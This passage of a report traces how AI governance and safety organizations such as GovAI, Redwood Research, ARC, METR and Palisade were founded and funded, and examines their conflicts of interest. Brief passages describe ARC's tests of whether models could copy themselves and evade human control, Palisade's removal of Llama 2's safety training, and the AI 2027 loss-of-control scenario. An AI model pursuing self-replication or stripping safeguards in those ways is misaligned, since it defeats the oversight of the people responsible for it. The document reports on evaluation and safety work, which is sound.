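GovAI could now hire and raise money freely, but it did not become legally independent for about three years. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor, which both sides meant to be temporary. The trustees of the sponsor's legal entity, later renamed Effective Ventures, had authority over GovAI. GovAI had its own advisory board but described the board's recommendations as "not yet binding". The first advisers were Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

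GovAI's separate legal entities date from 2024. Its *Team* page from that year lists an American 501(c)(3) charity that owns a British company. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* dates the British company to August 7, 2024. McCauley, Ord and Toner moved from the advisory board to the new board of directors. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined them, as did Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who had written an influential report on China's AI plans while at FHI.

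GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, for which it thanked Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn (through SFF), LTFF, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an unnamed nonprofit donor. Open Philanthropy made the largest documented grant, $2,537,600 over two years, through the Centre for Effective Altruism in December 2021. That is about two thirds of the year's total, if GovAI counted the whole grant in 2021. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy since 2020, over $600,000 from SFF and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

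Dafoe's new job also gave GovAI a tie to industry. A commenter on the EA Forum asked how a centre with a DeepMind employee as co-leader could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that staff with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decision, and later added that it did not accept donations from for-profit organizations. The donation rule did not cover the most obvious conflict, which was that Dafoe chaired the advisory board while leading DeepMind's work on AI strategy and governance.

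### Other organizations with founders or first leaders from FHI

The earliest case is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director. According to Sandberg, he did much to set it up while he was still FHI's administrator. He brought from FHI the experience of running such an institute inside an old university, which few people had in 2012.

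Owain Evans, a founder of the nonprofit Truthful AI, which studies how language models behave, worked on AI alignment at FHI. With two of the institute's research scholars, he created a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers. He was also the lead author of the 2021 paper *Truthful AI*, so the organization's name and original question both date from his time at Oxford.

At least two FHI researchers later started companies. Stuart Armstrong, one of its first technical AI safety researchers, co-founded Aligned AI, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. Toby Shevlane, who moved from FHI to GovAI, co-founded the forecasting company Mantic.

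The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington has a weaker link to FHI. Sandberg calls Jason Matheny, its founding director, an FHI alumnus, but that word can cover anything from a brief fellowship to a senior post. Matheny had previously run IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, which is a more obvious qualification for leading a security think tank. FHI and CSET both had ties to Matheny and money from Open Philanthropy, but CSET began at Georgetown and was not an FHI spin-out. The closer connection came later, when GovAI researchers went to work at CSET.

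The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is often grouped with the organizations that came out of FHI. The documented link is *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's readiness for extreme risks, which FHI researchers helped write and the think tank published. The report is evidence of a partnership, but not that the think tank came out of FHI. GovAI's long list of affiliates includes the heads of several other organizations, but it is likewise weak evidence of where those organizations came from.

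Sandberg connects the departures after 2020 with a new "ecosystem" of nonprofits. The freeze pushed people out, but the Cambridge centre was already eight years old by then, and CSET had opened the year before. FHI had always intended to develop neglected subjects and then let others take them over. Its short contracts also meant that people regularly needed new jobs.

### What passed on

GovAI inherited most of FHI's work on AI governance and several of the people doing it. Ben Garfinkel, who headed FHI's AI governance team, became GovAI's acting director, and GovAI was still in the same building as FHI when it relaunched. Open Philanthropy remained its main funder. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that Open Philanthropy paid for GovAI's research to learn how AI might develop and which goals would improve the outcome, questions that FHI had been asking for years.

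Dafoe and his co-authors published a GovAI paper on how AI systems could learn to cooperate. GovAI says the paper led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million foundation for research on the subject. Lewis Hammond, who had joined FHI in 2019, later became the foundation's acting executive director.

Some people from GovAI moved to evaluation organizations. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced models. Jide Alaga, a former GovAI research scholar, joined METR's policy staff. These moves connect FHI's governance work to both organizations through their staff, but don't make FHI a founder of either.

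No successor covers anything like FHI's range of subjects. Its researchers wrote about alien civilizations, brain emulation and the ethics of infinite worlds as well as AI, while GovAI concentrates on threats to security from general-purpose AI. GovAI has also avoided FHI's extreme informality, and one of its first tasks after leaving Oxford was to revise its management structure. An unnamed colleague quoted by Sandberg thought that FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, which an administrator probably could not reproduce by copying FHI's structure.

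### Academic or effective altruist?

At its founding, FHI was academic by every test in the previous section. No EA funder, sponsor or forum existed in 2005 to help it, so it does not meet even the broad threshold. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to a different network, the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hope to improve human bodies and minds radically through technology. FHI also helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew. In its early years, FHI was closer to the people who became rationalists than to effective altruism, a movement it later helped to shape.

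By 2018 Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder, which is the strongest evidence for calling the institute EA-linked. But FHI was already 13 years old by then and predated effective altruism, so it was not a product of the movement.

GovAI is harder to classify because it has two plausible founding dates. In 2018 it had an academic founder, an Oxford host and a parent institute that depended on Open Philanthropy, which is enough for the broad threshold. The 2021 nonprofit also meets the middle threshold, with Open Philanthropy's grant as evidence about money and Ord's place on the first advisory board as evidence about people. Ord had been Dafoe's colleague at FHI for years, so there is no reason to think the seat came with the grant. The strict threshold would require a founder's own statement. GovAI wrote in 2021 that it wanted to support "the longtermist AI governance community"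 (longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), but that describes the people it served and doesn't say that Dafoe was an effective altruist.

The academic label fits GovAI's research better than its finances. In 2021 its members published in political science journals such as *Security Studies* and *The Journal of Politics*, and its seminars included one with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. But after Oxford refused to let Dafoe hold two jobs, the charity that hosted GovAI and most of the funders GovAI named came from the effective altruism (EA) network or had close ties to it. Dafoe could have started GovAI without EA, as he had started at Yale, but moving a whole team out of a university would have been much harder.

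## From MIRI and the Berkeley safety community to Redwood Research

Redwood Research started in Berkeley in 2021 with no university backing and almost no research to show, but its founders were already known in the very small field of AI safety. That October, it introduced itself on the EA Forum and took questions. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, guessed there that about 100 people were working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) because they feared an existential catastrophe. He put about 30 of them at dedicated organizations, 30 in companies, 30 at universities and 10 on their own. He thought another 30 to 100 would join if the right institutions existed.

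Constellation, which grew out of Redwood, calls Berkeley the "cluster" of AI safety, a term from economic geography. Organizations that are close together share talent and infrastructure, find staff and funders more easily, and pick up knowledge that people rarely write down. Constellation offers office space in Berkeley, so it benefits if people accept this theory, but the theory fits Redwood's start well. A drawback of this closeness is that the people who judge a new organization may also advise it, fund it and socialize with its staff.

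### A change of project

Before Redwood, Buck Shlegeris spent two years as a researcher at MIRI. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that in mid-2021 Shlegeris and some other people gave up an earlier project, which he does not name, and decided to do experimental work on AI alignment instead. The group started with about six people. By October Redwood had ten staff, with Thomas as chief executive, Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer and part-time software engineer.

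Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* lists Thomas's degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science, and his publications on subjects including AI safety and quantum gravity. Of the three leaders, only Shlegeris has a documented job at MIRI.

MIRI's troubles may have mattered as much to Redwood's founding as the training it provided. Shlegeris recalled that the institute had "kind of given up on" its main line of research, which he had been working on. Universities were not an obvious alternative, because although some graduate students worried about AI taking over, their supervisors generally didn't, or hadn't thought much about the arguments. Someone with Shlegeris's interests had few places to work in 2021, which was a fairly good reason to start a new organization.

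Redwood also took over some of MIRI's standing among newcomers. Critics later reported that a speaker at a Berkeley training camp in the winter of 2022–23 told participants that only Paul Christiano had a good research agenda, that he sent all his ideas to Redwood, and that a job there was the best thing they could aim for. This reminded the critics of how people had talked about MIRI between 2015 and 2017, when it had published little that outsiders could assess and its admirers mostly relied on trust in its staff.

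The speaker exaggerated, but Christiano, who had just founded ARC, did propose one of Redwood's first projects. Redwood planned to collect ideas from researchers across the field, hire engineers to carry them out, and manage the work, so its leaders had to know those researchers.

### The first board and the people who vouched for it

Redwood's first board consisted of Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of Redwood's money. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* list Karnofsky as treasurer and Christiano as secretary for 2021 and 2022, both unpaid.

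Three prominent people endorsed Redwood when it launched. Christiano thought it had a good chance of significantly increasing the amount of useful applied research over the next five to ten years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy praised its software engineering and management. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, ranked it among the very best places for alignment research based on machine learning. All three were qualified to judge, but none was an outsider. Christiano sat on Redwood's board, Cotra worked for its main funder, and Soares ran the institute Shlegeris had come from. If Thomas's estimate of 100 people was about right, a qualified outsider would have been hard to find.

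Redwood meets the middle threshold for a link to EA. Open Philanthropy's early grants show a funding link, and Christiano's board seat shows a personal one, since Campos and Schiff count him among the central figures in EA's turn towards AI. Nothing suggests that his seat was a condition of a grant. Karnofsky's seat is less useful as evidence here because he came from Open Philanthropy. Shlegeris's time at MIRI is enough to meet the broad threshold for a link to the rationalist network.

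Redwood called itself a "longtermist" organization in 2021, but, as with GovAI, that is not enough for the strict threshold.

### Following the money

Open Philanthropy reports four general support grants to Redwood in 2021, totalling $9,420,000. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, reports two grants totalling $8,790,000. The two descriptions are otherwise almost word for word the same, so Good Ventures probably published an early version and never added the last two grants, which would total $630,000.

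In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million, to last 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) had listed $1,274,000 for Redwood from Jaan Tallinn in the first half of that year, its largest award of the round. Redwood's critics added up these sums in March 2023 and arrived at just over $21 million, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy. (They left out $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had awarded but Redwood never received.)

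More money followed in 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.3 million for Redwood's general support, and Good Ventures' *Constellation* records $3 million for the shared office that Redwood ran. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,098,000 for Redwood. Readers can check these figures against the tax returns.

| Year | Contributions on the tax return | Published grants | Difference |
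|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $9,420,000 | $4,480,000 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $10,700,000 + $1,274,000 | None |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $5,300,000 + $3,000,000 + $1,098,000 | None |

The returns for 2022 and 2023 match the published grants to the dollar. For 2021, $4.48 million has no published source. The money could have come from a private donor, another foundation or an unlisted Open Philanthropy grant. Redwood had raised almost $26 million by the end of 2022, about $4.5 million more than its critics counted.

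Open Philanthropy's published grants make up 81% of the money Redwood received in those three years. Its total share could be higher, because it may also have given some of the unexplained money.

Redwood at first had far more money than it could use. It spent $2.3 million in 2021 and finished the year with net assets of $11.6 million. In 2022 its spending rose more than fivefold, to $12.8 million, not all of it for research. The critics estimated that about $7 million of the $21 million they had counted was for the Constellation office, and Thomas asked readers to exclude the office when judging Redwood's research against its budget.

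### A shared office

Constellation was a meeting place by November 2021. In an announcement, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, said that people from MIRI, Redwood, Open Philanthropy, Lightcone and ARC often worked there. By May 2023, people from roughly 20 organizations were using it, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main donor, also paid Redwood for the space its own staff used.

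New organizations benefited from this arrangement. ARC's evaluations team, which later became METR, worked at Constellation while it was getting started. One of its members wrote in 2023 that the team had not had to find its own office, and that Redwood's training programmes had been its largest single source of staff, with three employees and two people on trial. By the spring of 2023, before it became independent, the team had received office space and several hires through Redwood, support that would not appear in a list of METR's grants.

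Constellation now has an incubator for new organizations and belongs to an independent nonprofit, which Thomas runs.

### The bootcamp

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) did more than any other training programme to widen Redwood's network. Shlegeris took the idea from his time at App Academy, a programming school he had moved to America to attend at 19. Many of his classmates there were older people trying to escape careers that had gone badly. They lived on the floor of an office and programmed most of the day. He wanted to recreate that energy, and he designed MLAB's curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, one of App Academy's founders.

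Redwood and Lightcone scheduled the bootcamp for January 3 to 22, 2022, and said they expected to invite "about 20 technically talented effective altruists". They offered free travel, housing and food. Engineers from alignment organizations would teach, and participants would join the lunches and events at Constellation. Twenty-eight people took part, according to Redwood's call for applications to a second bootcamp, which it planned for that August with about 40 places. More than three years later, Shlegeris recalled that the first bootcamp took place in December 2021 with around 40 people, but the figures from the time are more reliable than his memory.

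According to Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, the bootcamp's organizers had three aims of about equal weight. They wanted some participants to do safety research at Redwood, some to do it elsewhere, and some to do other work that Redwood considered valuable. Shlegeris's example of the last group was Beth Barnes, METR's founder, who he thought had found it useful to learn more machine learning. Greenblatt wrote teaching material for the bootcamp and helped teach it. He then joined Redwood and was its chief scientist by 2024.

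Shlegeris said about 70% of the motivation for the bootcamp was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety. One exception was a young trader at a well-known firm, who told the organizers he was very unlikely to give up his salary. Some years later, Shlegeris ran into him working on safety at an AI company. Shlegeris said that perhaps a majority of the participants now work in the field, but he accepted that many would have done so without the bootcamp. Nobody has compared them with the applicants Redwood turned down, so the size of the effect is unknown.

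The bootcamp probably strengthened the existing network more than it brought in people from outside. Machine learning students with no interest in EA could have applied, but the invitation was not aimed at them.

### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood on the EA Forum, after showing Redwood a draft. They thought Open Philanthropy had given too much money to an immature organization, and that conflicts of interest might be part of the reason. Thomas and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood on its research, replied in the comments.

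The critics wrote that Redwood hired almost exclusively from the EA movement. Neither Thomas nor Steinhardt disputed this, and the wording of the bootcamp announcement supports it. Hiring this way does not seem to have been a firm policy at the start. In October 2021 Thomas was unsure what share of an alignment organization's technical staff should care a lot about existential risk, and could imagine the right share being anywhere from 10% to 90%. But Redwood advertised on the EA Forum, trained effective altruists and ran an office full of people from EA-funded organizations, so most of the candidates it met would have come from the EA movement.

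The critics also complained that Redwood's staff lacked experience. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered equivalent to a new PhD. Shlegeris had worked as a software engineer for three years before MIRI, and an employee with a doctorate in machine learning had recently left. Steinhardt answered that Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with such doctorates. He rated Shlegeris as weaker on experiments but very strong on concepts, and some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris. Another commenter pointed out that senior researchers were among the scarcest people in the field, so advising Redwood to hire some was not very practical.

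Critics of Redwood's inexperience believed that more reading and outside advice would have shown it that its first research project was likely to fail. Thomas replied that his team had reviewed the literature, consulted experts and understood the state of the field. Steinhardt defended the choice of problem, arguing that any ambitious project that fails looks hopeless in hindsight. But he thought Redwood had spent several months on follow-up work that it could have abandoned after one or two, partly because it did not know the literature well. His account is more convincing than Thomas's because he had advised that work and was otherwise defending Redwood.

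Thomas conceded much more about management. He wrote that Redwood's research output was too low and that its most important error had been growing too quickly, which Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about several times. He regretted that some former employees had had an unexpectedly bad experience because of the rapid growth. By the critics' count, about ten people had been laid off or had otherwise left a research team that never exceeded 15, excluding interns. Thomas expected most of Redwood's value to come later, from producing more research per dollar than it had so far.

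Those warnings are relevant to the critics' most serious charge, a conflict of interest between funder and grantee. The critics pointed to Karnofsky's seat on the board, Open Philanthropy's use of the office, and personal relationships between people at the two organizations. Another commenter noticed that Thomas's reply didn't address any of this.

The warnings are some evidence that Karnofsky did not go easy on Redwood. Shlegeris remembers another case, from Redwood's early days, when it was competing with Anthropic for staff. Redwood felt pressure to look impressive and announced its first results too positively. Several people complained, "most helpfully" Karnofsky, and Redwood published an apology with a more careful description. A distant funder might have missed both problems. But private advice is a weak check if the funder gives the money anyway, and Open Philanthropy's August 2022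 grant was larger than its first four combined.

Redwood's closeness to Open Philanthropy, its main funder, may also have limited what others could learn about its work. Much of Redwood's research never appeared in public. The critics suggested that Redwood had little reason to write for outside evaluators when its main funder already knew its plans through the board and the office. Other donors then had less information than Open Philanthropy, and could either trust Open Philanthropy's judgement or not donate.

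More than ten people told the critics that they felt pressure at Constellation to conform or defer to others, including in lunch conversations. The ARC evaluator who had praised the office replied that she had never felt any need to defer there. But she said her experience might not be strong evidence, because she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes oblivious to things that bothered other people. Such complaints are hard to check, but some people probably were careful about what they said, since funders and applicants ate together.

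The critics argued that academic groups could have made better use of some of Redwood's money. They estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $3 million a year, and did not think Redwood's output was 3.5 times as good. One commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had more money than it could place, so a smaller grant to Redwood would not have helped anyone else. Steinhardt disagreed, writing that Redwood had also used up grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees because of the board connection. He added that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund several academics he considered obvious choices. He attributed this to a bias against academia.

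An Open Philanthropy grantmaker answered that nobody had rejected those academics. Steinhardt had sent a list of names in November and December 2022, when applications from groups that had lost their FTX money were taking up all the grantmaker's time. The grantmaker admitted that some of the academics should have been approached sooner, and planned to talk to several people on the list between April and June. If the grantmaker's time was the main constraint, researchers who shared an office with Open Philanthropy's staff had an advantage over the professors on Steinhardt's list, even if nobody intended it.

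## Former AI company staff as founders: ARC, METR and later evaluators

Redwood's critics complained that its staff had too little experience with machine learning. Founders who have worked at an AI company seldom face that objection. They have usually trained or studied large models, and they know how a company decides what to test before a release. They also know people at the company who can help them get access to an unreleased model. But the job can also leave them with shares in the company, a contract that limits what they may say about it, and friends whose work they must now evaluate.

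### ARC begins with one person

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He had run its language model alignment team, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, and had led research on training AI systems from human preferences, a method companies later used for chatbots. He spent a few months planning, working on theory and taking time off. That spring he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with one staff member.

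Christiano announced ARC as a theory group. He wanted to find ways to make an AI system try to do what people intend, and he thought there was a good chance leading companies would use some of the results within a few years. He also expected to do some experiments, forecasting and strategy. He did not mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities, which became the best-known work to come out of ARC.

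ARC needed little money at first because Christiano was doing theoretical work alone. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in March 2022, more than a year after he left OpenAI, and later added $1.25 million over two years. Redwood had received far more from Open Philanthropy in 2021 alone. FTX's founders also financed a grant to ARC in 2022. In describing both of its grants, Open Philanthropy stressed methods that companies could adopt in existing systems, so Christiano's years at OpenAI were probably part of ARC's appeal.

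### Barnes and the first tests

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined ARC. In an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she said that at first she and Christiano mostly talked about what a good AI company should do and how tests might fit in. This work gradually became a separate team, ARC Evals. (LTFF helped pay for Filan's podcast, and he has since joined METR.)

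OpenAI contacted ARC about GPT-4 as part of its red-teaming programme, in which outsiders look for ways a model can fail or cause harm. Anthropic gave ARC early access to Claude. ARC published its account of both tests on March 17, 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, is now listed as METR's.

The team was new and had no record as an evaluator, but OpenAI had employed both of its leaders, Barnes and Christiano. Barnes did not say this was why OpenAI invited them, though strangers with the same plan would probably have waited much longer for access to an unreleased model.

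ARC's team wanted to know whether a model could act on its own in ways that people could not easily stop. The team started with a scenario, such as a model finding computers to run copies of itself and paying for them. It then worked out what the model would have to do and turned those activities into tasks that testers could run repeatedly and score. Each step loses some realism; for example, a tester can't let a model pay a real criminal gang for servers. ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tested could not yet carry out such a plan.

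Barnes told Filan that ARC had lacked the access a proper evaluation would need, and could draw reasonable conclusions only because GPT-4 was fairly limited. The team had also forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things ARC had thought it couldn't do. The actual number was at the low end of the forecast, which is some evidence that the tests had not missed much.

ARC worked under nondisclosure agreements and needed permission to publish its research. Barnes described these projects as research collaborations and said nobody should rely on METR to make sure the companies behaved. METR had no right of access and no power to tell the companies what to do. She seemed puzzled that so many people had believed otherwise.

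### Advising the companies

From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what companies should promise to do if a test found a dangerous ability. This work led to the responsible scaling policy, in which a company states the conditions under which it will stop building more capable models until it has better protections. Anthropic published the first one. Barnes thought the central idea came mostly from her team, though she allowed that Anthropic may have developed some of it independently.

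Knowing how the companies worked helped the team see that they were too different for the single standard it had first considered. Google already had staff who protected Gmail data on machines with no network connection, so it could meet a demanding security rule fairly easily. OpenAI had no such team. A rule that allowed for every case would have been very complicated, and a simple one would have been far too strict for some companies. The team decided to let each company set its own limits and hoped that outside pressure would improve those limits.

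This work also gave METR a stake in the policies it was judging. When Filan asked Barnes in 2024 how good the existing ones were, she praised Anthropic's for its clear commitments and found OpenAI's vaguer about when the company would stop. She also said that she knew Anthropic's best because she had been more involved with it, and that she had not read Google DeepMind's closely. Her criticism of OpenAI's policy may well have been right, but she was comparing a document she had helped with against others she knew less well. Any evaluator who also advises companies will sometimes be in this position.

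Contacts at the companies also helped in smaller ways. METR needed skilled people to try its tasks so that it could compare models with humans, but the best machine learning engineers were hard to hire. An Anthropic engineer who tried one task scored zero because they spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. Barnes used the example to explain why a single bad result, by a human or a model, is weak evidence of ability.

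### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals announced on September 19, 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on December 4 it took the name METR, according to METR's *Updates*. METR calls its time at ARC an incubation period. The team had spent more than a year hiring staff and building a reputation with ARC as its legal home. Christiano served on METR's board and as a technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with it.

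Some early researchers came from organizations described in earlier sections. METR's *Megan Kinniment* lists work at FHI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Wijk was a summer fellow at MIRI and FHI in 2019, and others came through Redwood's training programmes. The team's industry experience came mainly from its leaders.

The source of METR's first funding depends on when METR is considered to have started. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, dates its founding to 2023, the year it split from ARC. Barnes began the work in 2022 with ARC's funding. Open Philanthropy had given ARC grants for general support, which ARC could have spent on either team. If METR began in 2022, its first funding came at least partly from the EA network.

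The new organization's first large sum came from a very different set of donors. It was about $17 million through the Audacious Project in October 2024, METR's share of the money for Canary, its joint project with RAND. RAND's *Canary* confirms the source of the money but gives no amounts.

METR listed several members of the Audacious Project's funding collective, including the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, Emerson Collective, ELMA Philanthropies, and the Skoll and Valhalla foundations, but did not say which of them had paid for Canary. The list is good evidence that METR had reached mainstream philanthropy, but it does not show that Gates or Scott personally chose to support AI evaluations.

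The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) used company experience to appeal to donors, saying that the METR and RAND teams included former AI industry experts and that METR had established credibility with top developers. It set a goal of making rigorous safety tests available for any new AI system by 2027. METR would focus on what models could do on their own, while RAND studied misuse such as biological attacks. By then, donors new to AI safety could judge METR by its work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had obtained partly through its founders' connections.

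### Shares and silence

Barnes still owned OpenAI shares when she joined ARC. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had sold them all in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. OpenAI allowed sales only at certain times and would not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021, while still at the company, she had made a legally binding pledge to give 80% of the proceeds to charity.

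She therefore probably owned shares in OpenAI during at least some of the work on GPT-4. The pledge left her a fifth of their value, so she still stood to gain, though much less. There is no sign that this affected the tests, but owning the shares would break Anthropic's current rule against evaluators holding equity.

The contract Barnes signed when she left OpenAI was harder to deal with. In it she agreed never to disparage the company and never to reveal that she had agreed to this, as OpenAI had asked of departing staff for years. The LessWrong post listed former employees who might be bound by such terms, at least 12 of them in AI policy and six in safety evaluations. The idea was that if enough people announced their release from the terms, the silence of the others would become informative.

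One commenter, who had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under the same terms, doubted that they made much difference, because people in policy and evaluation usually avoid attacking companies anyway, so as not to look partisan. Others replied that the terms matter in the rare case when an evaluator does need to speak, especially if nobody knows about them. The second argument is stronger, because people rely on an evaluator most in that case. By then much of the practical problem had gone. Barnes reported that OpenAI had told her by email that it was releasing her, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had investigated the agreements, was confident that OpenAI had dropped them for most people.

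Barnes doubted the threat of losing money had ever affected her. She had assumed the clause could not forbid reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who kept agreements and could be trusted with secrets. Evaluators need that reputation to get any access, even if they never worked for the company.

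She considered other pressures more important than the clause. Confidentiality agreements covered anything she had learned inside OpenAI or through METR's work with it. Companies could also punish a critic informally, for example by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. She also wanted METR to be a neutral expert, and compared it to the people who measure air quality in a chicken barn rather than those who write angry letters or film undercover.

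METR has since made some of these limits more formal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information, including details of METR's funding and relationships with companies, into six levels of secrecy. Such rules make it easier for companies to share secrets but harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest. Publication rights have improved since earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. The agreements behind its 2026 risk report gave companies no veto over the industry-wide findings.

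Selling shares permanently resolves one conflict of interest, but founders can also return to the companies they left. After a period in government, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He no longer has a role at METR, but his earlier connection to it means that a person from an evaluator's past now helps oversee a company it evaluates.

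### Three later foundings

Jeffrey Ladish worked on information security at Anthropic before founding Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies and demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour. In October 2023, Palisade researchers showed that they could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. Ladish's security background was useful because the work consisted of attacking a system's protections. Because anyone could download Llama 2, Palisade could do the work without a company's help and publish its findings without asking permission.

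Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal helped bring the agreements to public attention. He then started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI research speeds up until people lose control. By 2026 its office was one floor above METR's in Berkeley.

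The AI Futures Project does not evaluate models or need early access to them. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI mostly gave him authority. Readers took his forecast more seriously because he had worked there and had been willing to lose money to keep the right to criticize the company. Barnes needed the companies' cooperation, so she had good reason to be more careful in public.

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later advised the company on how ready the world was for advanced AI. He left in October 2024 after six years there, and in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops standards for outside audits of AI companies but does not conduct the audits itself. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, from backers including Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization Halcyon Futures and Geoff Ralston, a former president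 of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Unlike METR, it also accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

Brundage had been interested in audits for years. While at OpenAI he led a report, *Toward Trustworthy AI*, on how developers could let outsiders check their claims. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduces its long author list, which includes Barnes, GovAI's Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, and CSET's Helen Toner. People from a company, two universities and several future evaluators were writing together before most of the evaluators existed.

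### The company as a stop on an older path

All five founders came out of AI companies, but each had done something connected to existential risk before joining one.

| Founder | Company | Before joining it | Organization founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Wrote a paper with MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, in 2013 | ARC |
| Beth Barnes | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Started a student society at Cambridge on improving the long-run future | METR |
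| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic | Wrote on LessWrong in 2020 about whether nuclear war could cause extinction | Palisade Research |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Worked at AI Impacts, a forecasting group close to MIRI, and the Center on Long-Term Risk | AI Futures Project |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Research fellow at FHI | AVERI |

The evidence is strongest for Christiano and Kokotajlo. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that the funder consulted Christiano about AI risk when he was a doctoral student. EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* states that he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at FHI. Kokotajlo had held two jobs in the rationalist and EA networks before OpenAI hired him.

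Barnes's student society suggests that she cared about the long-run future before she worked in industry, but it wasn't a job or fellowship at an EA organization. A LessWrong post is even weaker evidence about Ladish, since anyone can write one. Brundage's fellowship is an institutional tie, but FHI was an Oxford research institute and many people went there for academic reasons, so the fellowship doesn't show that he was an effective altruist.

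OpenAI also had ties to the EA network. Open Philanthropy (2017) said in explaining its grant to the company that Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Someone could therefore join OpenAI's safety team in those years and stay in the same social circle.

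There is still a good case for calling METR an industry organization. Barnes learned to evaluate models at OpenAI, and the company's invitation to test GPT-4 gave her team a track record that nobody else had. A group of effective altruists with the same money and no company experience might have written thoughtful papers about evaluation, but it would have struggled to get access to an unreleased model. Brundage's six years at OpenAI likewise explain much more about AVERI than his earlier time at Oxford does.

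The case against rests on evidence other than the founder's last job. No AI company provided the initial funding for ARC or METR, hosted either one, or started either as a project. ARC hosted METR, Open Philanthropy supported ARC, and Christiano sat on METR's board. METR's best-known result also depended little on inside contacts. To measure how quickly AI agents are improving, METR paid software developers to do a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to successive models, and plotted the length of task that each model could complete. Skilled researchers with enough money could have done this without having worked at OpenAI.

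ARC meets the middle threshold for a link to EA. Christiano's work for Open Philanthropy is a personal link, and Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC are a financial one. Even if the job led to the grants and the two should count only once, the FTX grant is separate evidence because it came from a different part of the EA network.

METR also meets the middle threshold, because ARC hosted it and Barnes had trained at Redwood's EA-oriented bootcamp. She attended the bootcamp while still at OpenAI, so this tie is not evidence of an older path. AVERI meets at least the broad threshold because of Coefficient Giving's support.

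"Industry" therefore accurately describes where these founders last worked, but it covers only part of their backgrounds. It also groups together very different careers. Brundage worked at OpenAI for many years after a fellowship at Oxford, while Kokotajlo spent about two years there after working for groups that already shared his worries.

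## Incubation at Rethink Priorities: Epoch AI and Apollo Research

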